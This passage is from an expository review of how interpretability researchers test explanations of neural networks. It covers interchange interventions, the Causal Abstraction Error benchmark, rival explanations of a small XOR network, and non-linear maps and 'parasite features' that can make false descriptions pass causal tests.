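| What is swapped in from the second input | a and b afterwards | P and Q afterwards |
|---|---|---|
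| Neuron a | 6 and −1 | 2.5 and 3.5 |
| Neuron b | 3 and 4 | 3.5 and −0.5 |
| The sum a + b | 7 and 3 | 5 and 2 |

Swapping either neuron's value changes both variables, to values that neither input had. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, one follows the sum a + b, which depends only on P, and the other follows the difference a − b, which depends only on Q. Swapping along the first axis then changes P without changing Q, as the researcher wanted. Lorenz and Tull show that such "distributed" abstractions fit the same general account as those that assign whole variables to groups.

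### Ten systems with known explanations

Méloux and colleagues' July 2026 benchmark evaluates the tests used to judge whether an explanation of a system is correct. It contains ten systems with agreed explanations. The researchers wrote out the map between each system and its explanation by hand, then changed the system, the explanation or the map so that they no longer matched.

| System | Low level | High level | One change that breaks the match |
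|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 interacting particles | Law relating pressure, volume and temperature | Wrong power of temperature |
| Predators and prey | Individual animals | Equations for population sizes | Prey breed 1.5 times as fast |
| Heat in one dimension | 1,000 drifting particles | Heat equation | Heat doesn't spread |
| Heat in two dimensions | Vibrating 16 × 16 lattice | Heat equation | Heat spreads ten times too fast |
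| Magnet | Simulated atoms with spins | Simpler model on a rigid grid | Spins affect each other twice as strongly |
| Small transformer | The network's states | Program that ranks numbers | Reversed ranks |
| Fly embryo genes | Gene activity in six cells | A signal from one cell turns on a gene in its neighbours | Cells that aren't neighbours |
| Two-bit adder | Wires | Addition | One type of logic gate in place of another |
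| Half-adder | Transistor voltages | Logic gates | One type of logic gate in place of another |
| 6502 processor | Transistors or gates | Gates or instructions | One bit stuck at 0 |

The processor is the one Jonas and Kording studied. Méloux and colleagues used these systems to compare more than thirty measures of how well an explanation fits. They rescaled the scores to a range of 0 to 1 and required a score of at most 0.10 for a true explanation and at least 0.15 for a false one.

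Observational measures compare the explanation's outputs with the system's in normal operation. They can't distinguish between two mechanisms that produce the same outputs, which is the problem degeneracy creates in studies of the crab's stomach rhythm. Functional measures compare how the outputs change when the inputs change, but they also don't cover what happens between input and output.

Information-theoretic measures do examine a system's internal states, but they measure what information those states contain, and a system can contain information it doesn't use, as the three-unit network did in x₃. Some of these measures also gave high error scores to true explanations, because they responded to details of the data unrelated to cause and effect. A few functional measures did the same, although Méloux and colleagues warn that they used too few samples to test one of these, the Sobol indices,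 fairly.

The causal measures, which compare what happens after interventions, were best at separating true explanations from false ones, though some did better than others.

### Six explanations that look right

Méloux and colleagues built six small cases to find out what each measure misses. In each case, a false explanation matches the system's normal behaviour or fails only under particular interventions. In the second case, "a xor b" is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1.

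| Case | The system | The false explanation | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The final number of prey depends on the starting populations and a resource | It depends only on the starting populations | Misses it |
| 2 | y = m or (a xor b) | y = m | Misses it |
| 3 | m = 2x, z = m + 3 | m = 3x, z = ⅔m + 3 | Misses it |
| 4 | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | Detects it |
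| 5 | y is 1 if m is at least 2 (inputs only ever make m 0 or 2) | y is 1 if m is at least 1 | Detects it |
| 6 | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | Misses it |

No observational, functional or information-theoretic measure reliably detected all six. In cases 4 and 6, for instance, y always equals 3x + 2 in both the system and the explanation, so recordings can't show whether m causes y or merely accompanies it.

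Interchange accuracy misses the third case because it compares only outputs. Suppose x is 1 on the first input and 4 on the second. Swapping m gives 8 in the system and 12 in the explanation, but the next step turns both into 11 because the errors in the two steps cancel. Setting m directly to 6 exposes the errors, because the system then gives 9 and the explanation gives 7.

Two of the other results are puzzling. In the sixth case, the same swap should change y from 5 to 14 in the system and leave it at 5 in the explanation, so interchange accuracy should detect the error. In the fifth, swapping values from ordinary runs should reveal nothing, because m is never 1 in those runs. Méloux and colleagues report the opposite in both cases and don't explain why, so these two results may depend on how they implemented the measure. The measure's failures in the first three cases follow more directly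 from what it doesn't test.

### Disturbing the parts left out

The first two explanations fail because of parts they leave out. In the second, a and b normally do nothing, and setting m would never reveal an error. But if m is 0 and a disturbance sets a to 1, y becomes 1 when it should be 0 under the explanation. Checking whether the parts an explanation leaves out are irrelevant tests its faithfulness.

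To take another example, if someone explained the imaginary animal's turning only by the number of active relays, every swap between relays would support the explanation. Only disturbing the tonic unit would show that the explanation omits that unit's effect.

Whether the tonic unit makes the explanation false depends partly on how the explanation is stated. The claim "Each active relay adds 0.2 to the chance of a turn" is false if it is meant to hold whatever the other units do, but true if it specifies that the tonic unit is active. With the faithfulness test, researchers have to state such conditions, which seems useful even when they don't want to treat every background condition as part of the mechanism.

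### The Causal Abstraction Error

Méloux and colleagues combined these ideas in a measure called the Causal Abstraction Error:

CAE = average of D(E(Y | do(ν)), τ(M(Y | do(μ))))

Here ν is an intervention on the explanation, μ is a matching intervention on the system, and Y stands for the variables to compare. D measures how far apart the two results are. To estimate the error, one repeats the following steps.

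1. Choose at random how many high-level variables to set, which ones, and to what values.
2. Choose at random a low-level state that matches those values.
3. On some trials, also replace the activity of the leftover parts with noise.
4. Run the system and the explanation, translate the system's result into high-level terms, and measure the difference.

The error is the average difference. Suppose D is the absolute difference, and the experimenter sets the mean of a and b to 1 using the three states in the first table equally often. If the output is a + b, the explanation "output = 2m" has an error of 0. If the output is a − b, the best single prediction is 0, with an error of (2 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1.33. Carrying out an intervention in several ways therefore reveals when it is ambiguous. The experimenter can also set several high-level variables at once, which can reveal interactions that changing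 one at a time would miss.

An alternative version starts with a random low-level intervention and translates it into a higher-level one. The same explanations have no error under both versions, but a particular error may show up sooner with one than with the other.

With the noise in step 3, the Causal Abstraction Error detected all six false explanations. Without the noise, it missed the first two. In the first case, its score was near 0 without the noise and near 1 with it. In the fifth case, however, the noise sometimes pushed the system into states that never occur naturally, which raised the error of the true explanation and made the false one harder to tell apart from it. The same difficulty arises when choosing what to put in place of a removed part.

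The score also shows how wrong an explanation is and under what conditions. In a thin gas at a suitable temperature, the ideal gas law had an error of 0.02, based on ten samples. The error rose as the gas became denser. The Van der Waals equation, which allows for the size of the particles and the attraction between them, stayed accurate at higher densities before it failed too. Similarly, an explanation of a neural network might be correct for short sentences and wrong for long ones, and a single score averaged over both would hide the difference.

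When researchers explain a system in stages, the total error is at most the sum of the errors at each stage, under some conditions on how they choose the interventions. For example, if a description of neurons in terms of features has an error of 0.02, and a description of those features as an algorithm has an error of 0.05, then the algorithm describes the neurons with an error of at most 0.07.

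### How many interventions are enough

In most of the systems, about 30 random interventions were enough to reliably tell true explanations from false ones. The gas needed more because its results varied more from run to run.

The number depends mainly on how often the error shows. If a false explanation gives the wrong answer on a fraction p of the sampled inputs, the chance that n of them reveal the error at least once is

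1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Detecting an error that appears on a fraction p of inputs with 95% probability takes about 3/p interventions. That is 29 interventions for an error on a tenth of inputs, 299 for a hundredth, and about three million for a millionth.

Méloux and colleagues tested this with transformers that ranked lists of 2 to 15 numbers. The false explanation gave the first number the wrong rank only when that number was the smallest in the list, as it is in one of every 15 lists of 15 numbers. The number of interventions needed rose in proportion to the length of the list, as the formula predicts, and did not depend on the network's complexity. This is encouraging for testing explanations of large networks. But many of the benchmark's false explanations, such as the reversed ranks, are wrong on a large share of inputs. Thirty random interventions would probably not reveal that an explanation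 of a chatbot fails only on a rare kind of request.

### Limits of the benchmark

None of the ten systems is a trained neural network. The transformer is tiny, and a compiler wrote its weights from the ranking program, so its parts match the program's variables much more neatly than the parts of a trained network probably would. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well the measure would work on a language model.

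The processor is also an easier case than it sounds, because the researchers compared register values at each level and never included individual transistors as variables. A low error shows that the simulations match on what the chip's instructions do. It doesn't identify the transistors that make up the adder, which is what Jonas and Kording would have wanted to know. The gas is similar, because the simulator already outputs pressure, volume and temperature, and the map copies them.

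Most of the systems have no leftover parts, so they can't test faithfulness. Méloux and colleagues say that only the two-bit adder and the fly genes have any, but their detailed description of the adder contradicts this. The evidence that disturbing leftover parts matters comes mainly from the first two of the six small cases, which they designed for the purpose. They also designed the measure that passed every test, and they suggest that future versions include other people's systems and perhaps blind evaluations.

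All the explanations in the benchmark are deterministic. If a system behaves randomly, as the gas does, the measure can compare the range of results at each level, but not what would have happened on a particular occasion with the same random events. Neuroscientists would face this restriction in any animal. They would also have to impose many chosen activity patterns and disturb the neurons they had left out, but current methods can target only a tiny fraction of a mammal's neurons individually.

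Finally, the measure takes the map as given. Méloux and colleagues accept that a complicated enough map could let a bad explanation pass. Keeping the groups of units separate, disturbing the leftover parts and setting several variables at once make this harder but don't rule it out.

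## Can a false description pass the causal tests?

A description of a network can match the result of every intervention that researchers try and still be wrong about how the network works. Researchers can show this by finding two descriptions of the same network that contradict each other but both pass the tests, since at least one of them must be false.

### Many explanations of one small network

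In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then searched for rival descriptions of the network with the two procedures that interpretability researchers generally use.

One procedure is to find a circuit first and then work out what it does. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. On average, 535.8 sets of labels fitted a circuit's activity, or about 45,500 explanations across the 85 circuits.

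A single neuron can have more than one label because its label depends on which levels of activity count as "on". Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if anything above 0.5 counts as on, and an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5. Both labels are acceptable as long as the later neurons can be labelled to match.

In the other procedure, researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR, for example, can be computed as "at least one but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and these two algorithms have different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

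The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first procedure and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had fewer spare neurons. This is mildly encouraging for large models, which have to perform many tasks. But a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

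The first set of counts probably exaggerates the disagreement, because 85 circuits in a network with only six hidden neurons must share many of their parts. Running a circuit alone also shows only that it is sufficient, not that the intact network relies on it. The 159 mappings are more worrying because they passed a test that intervenes on the whole network. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

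Someone who only wants to predict or control the network may not mind having several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities and make identical predictions. The comparison may not hold for networks, though, because two explanations that agree on every intervention tried so far might disagree about the next one.

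### Maps that do the computing

The search above matched variables to whole neurons. Distributed alignment search allows more freedom by learning a rotation of a layer's activity, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be even that simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five assumptions:

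- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
- Two different inputs never produce identical activity in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activity pattern that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

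The theorem covers only interchange interventions. Its proof uses the fact that the map can act as a lookup table. Suppose a network computes XOR, and someone proposes that it first computes v, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and then outputs 1 if at least one input is 1 and v is 0. If so, replacing the value of v in a run on (1, 0) with its value from a run on (1, 1) should change the output from 1 to 0.

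Each input produces a distinct pattern of activity, so the map can list the value of v that goes with each pattern. No real input combines (1, 0) with v = 1, so the map can assign this combination to any unused pattern, including one that makes the network answer 0. The swap then gives the predicted answer even if the network never uses v.

The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. They compared three kinds of map: individual neurons, rotations, and a non-linear map made from a second, reversible neural network. In one task, a small network was trained to determine whether two pairs of objects both match or both don't. Rotations located the variables for whether each pair matches in the early layers, but did much worse in the third. The non-linear map was close to perfectly accurate in every layer. The most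 complex map still reached more than 80% accuracy in a network with random weights.

The results for language models were more extreme. The task was again to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, now with many different names. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. A non-linear map matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained Pythia models, and less accurately to two small trained models that never learned the task. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but in practice the map also matched the algorithm to networks that couldn't.

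Not every attempt worked. In the four-object task, an algorithm that only copied the first object stayed at about 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues think the non-linear map was too small, since the information seemed to be present.

A researcher who responds by allowing only rotations would miss anything a network stores non-linearly, and there is evidence that networks store some things this way. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, and they call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma.

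### Using a direction that is normally inactive

Even a simple map can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping activity along a chosen direction can make a model behave as if a feature had changed, when the swap has instead activated a "dormant" pathway.

The following network shows how a false description can pass a causal test. A feature is either −1 or +1, and the output is the sign of r + 3q. A researcher takes the value of p + q from a run where the feature is +1 and swaps it into a run where the feature is −1, leaving p − q unchanged.

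| Unit | Normal behaviour | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Equals the feature, but has no outgoing connections | −1 | 0 |
| q | Always 0, but could drive the output | 0 | 1 |
| r | Carries the feature to the output | −1 | −1 |
| Output | Matches the feature | −1 | +1 |

The swap works every time, both ways, so p + q passes the test. But p has no effect, q is never active in a normal run, and the swap doesn't change r, the unit the network uses. Makelov and colleagues concluded that researchers need further evidence that a direction is faithful, not that they should stop swapping directions.

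Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that using directions that later layers don't use need not be an error. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), their argument is that a network's real signal may lie partly along such directions. For example, an early layer might write a feature equally into two neurons when the next layer uses only one of them. Swapping the sum of the two neurons would involve the unused neuron but would still swap the network's own signal. Méloux and colleagues report that the reply also included a more pragmatic argument, that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the model.

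I think Wu and colleagues are right that an ignored direction proves nothing by itself. But their point doesn't resolve the problem with the example in the table, because q, the part that moves the output there, never carries the feature in a normal run. The swap does control the output, so it counts as a success if the goal was to control the network, but not if the goal was to learn how it works.

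### Parasite features

*Parasite Features*, which shares several authors with the 2025 paper on unrestricted maps, describes a similar error that doesn't require a dormant pathway. Suppose a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects in number ("the key is", "the keys are"), and has an internal direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. If we add a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, but give it no outgoing weights, the model behaves exactly as before, and gender has no influence on its verbs.

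An alignment map can nevertheless make gender seem to control number. For any linear map, swapping one coordinate changes the model's state as follows:

new state = old state + d × w

Here d is how much the two inputs differ along the direction the map reads, and w is the direction in which it writes the change. With a rotation, these directions must be the same, but a more general linear map can read gender and write mostly to number.

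Suppose the model's state is (gender, number), and the verb is plural when number is above zero. A researcher runs the model on "The man next to the counter" and swaps in the coordinate from "The woman next to the counter". Both subjects are singular, so number starts at −1 in both runs.

| Map | Values of the gender neuron | State before | State after | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 45° | −1 and 1 | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | Undecided |
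| Rotation by 45° | −3 and 3 | (−3, −1) | (0, 2) | Plural |
| Linear map that reads gender and adds it to both | −1 and 1 | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | Plural |

The linear map succeeds where the rotation fails because it can pass on the whole difference in gender and amplify it if necessary. A rotation can't amplify anything, so it succeeds only if the gender signal is large compared with the number signal. Sutter and colleagues proved general versions of both results. A linear map can always join two directions if one separates the inputs into tight enough groups and the other reliably steers the output. A rotation can also join them, but under stricter conditions. The two directions don't need to be related in the model's own computation in either case.

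Real models contain directions that separate masculine from feminine subjects, even without an added gender neuron, so Sutter and colleagues tried to make gender control verb number in Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters. Their map was a rotation followed by a general linear map on two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. They trained it on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 others. It produced strong effects in many layers, more consistently than a plain rotation did.

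They repeated the experiment on two other models. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best map changed the odds between singular and plural verbs by a factor of about 17 in the intended direction, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the factor was about 12 for both kinds of map, which may mean that the rotation had also found a parasite feature. These factors are converted from the paper's logarithmic scores.

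The second experiment used a plausible hypothesis, unlike the claim that gender controls verb number. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Researchers had proposed that Llama 3.1 8B has an internal variable for this carry. The model gets more than 99% of such sums right, but searches using rotations had failed to find the variable. If it exists, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Such swaps worked well with the slightly more flexible map.

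Sutter and colleagues then trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9. Every amount worked in at least 96.6% of tests. Adding correctly doesn't require a variable that makes a carry change the answer by 7. The success of the change of 10 is therefore very weak evidence for the hypothesis, although these results don't prove that it was spurious.

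Removing the two directions the map used lowered the model's addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The model can therefore add almost as well without the map's two directions, although self-repair could be hiding part of their contribution.

The researchers also moved the model's state to many points in the plane formed by the two directions and recorded how the answer changed. For the parasite features, the inputs differed along one diagonal of the plane, but the output changed along the other. For genuine subject-verb number agreement, the singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. Plots like these are a useful check, at least when a map has few enough dimensions to draw.

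Sutter and colleagues conclude that high accuracy under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, even with linear maps or rotations. They don't recommend giving up flexible maps, because some variables may be impossible to find without them. A parasite feature also doesn't show that the proposed variable is absent, since Llama might still represent the carry in some non-linear way.

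### Which errors the safeguards catch

Using simpler maps is the most direct protection against maps that do the computing themselves. It also makes parasite features rarer, without eliminating them. It doesn't help with the rival explanations of the XOR network, whose maps were already simple, or with dormant pathways, which a rotation can activate.

Testing on new inputs can reveal that a map has memorised its training examples, but only if the inputs differ from those examples in a relevant way. The non-linear maps for the language models did well on new sentences that reused the training names, but Sutter and colleagues found that they failed when the names were also new. Parasite features can survive this test. In a further experiment in *Parasite Features*, a map made Llama's judgement of whether a sentence was positive or negative depend on whether its subject was food or entertainment.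 On nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, the map still made the intended answer 37 times more likely relative to the other. New inputs don't help with XOR, because it has only four possible inputs apart from noise.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one also exposes maps that are too powerful. If a map scores 100% on random weights, the same score on a trained network doesn't show what training produced. Even when a complex map succeeds on both networks, comparing simpler maps can be informative. In the Pythia experiments, simpler maps began to work as training went on, and the linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's accuracy. This suggests that training made the variable easier to find, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formalise this intuition.

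An untrained network is probably a poor control for parasite features, because training may create the directions they exploit. A better control seems to be trying to fit a deliberately absurd hypothesis, such as a carry that changes the answer by 7. If the absurd hypothesis scores as well as the serious one, the score isn't evidence for either.

Researchers can detect the dormant pathway in the example above by disturbing the parts that the explanation leaves out. The claim that p + q determines the output implies that r doesn't matter, and changing r would show that it does. In their 2026 benchmark, Méloux and colleagues criticise existing measures for mostly leaving the researcher's choice of relevant parts untested. Disturbing the omitted parts might also rule out some of the 85 XOR circuits, but it can't distinguish between two sets of labels for the same neurons, because both leave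 out the same parts. The test is also hard to apply to the carry hypothesis. The parts of Llama outside the supposed carry variable include those that hold the digits, so disturbing them should change the answer even if the hypothesis is true.

Checking whether an intervention pushes activity outside its normal range, as Vinograd and colleagues did in mice, also helps with dormant pathways. In the example, this check would show that q is always 0 in normal operation. The check may miss parasite features, because the direction that controls verb number is active in ordinary sentences. The swap can therefore leave the model in a state that often occurs, but not for that input.

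The last safeguard concerns explanations that are true for some inputs and false for others. In May 2026, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, proposed replacing the single score with a division of the inputs:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Find a part of the network that seems to match the proposed variable.
3. Link two inputs if swapping that part between them gives the predicted answer in both directions, and look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked.
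4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, and examine what it relies on.

The demonstration used GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to compute "(A and B) or C", where each of the three statements was true half the time. One location in the network seemed to hold the final answer, with an accuracy of about 78%. Dividing the inputs into groups showed that this description worked within a group where "A and B" was false. For those inputs, the final answer is the same as C, so the location could have held only C.

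The accuracy fits this reading well. Suppose the place holds only C and the three statements are independent. A swap then gives the wrong result only when "A and B" is true for exactly one of the two inputs and C is false for the input that supplies the swapped activity. The chance of this is 3/8 × 1/2 = 3/16, so the expected accuracy is about 81%. Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the explanation as a separate variable and repeated the procedure. This led them to A as a further step.

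The method therefore helps to repair an explanation as well as test it, but a high score within a group can be trivial. In the other group, "A and B" was always true, which made the final answer always true, so any swap between those inputs would have matched the prediction, whatever the tested part of the network held. Researchers could also select the inputs that happen to suit an explanation, so it matters that the classifier can recognise the groups among inputs it hasn't seen. Dividing the inputs would do little to expose a parasite feature like the carry that changes the answer by 7, because its swaps match the prediction for nearly all of them.
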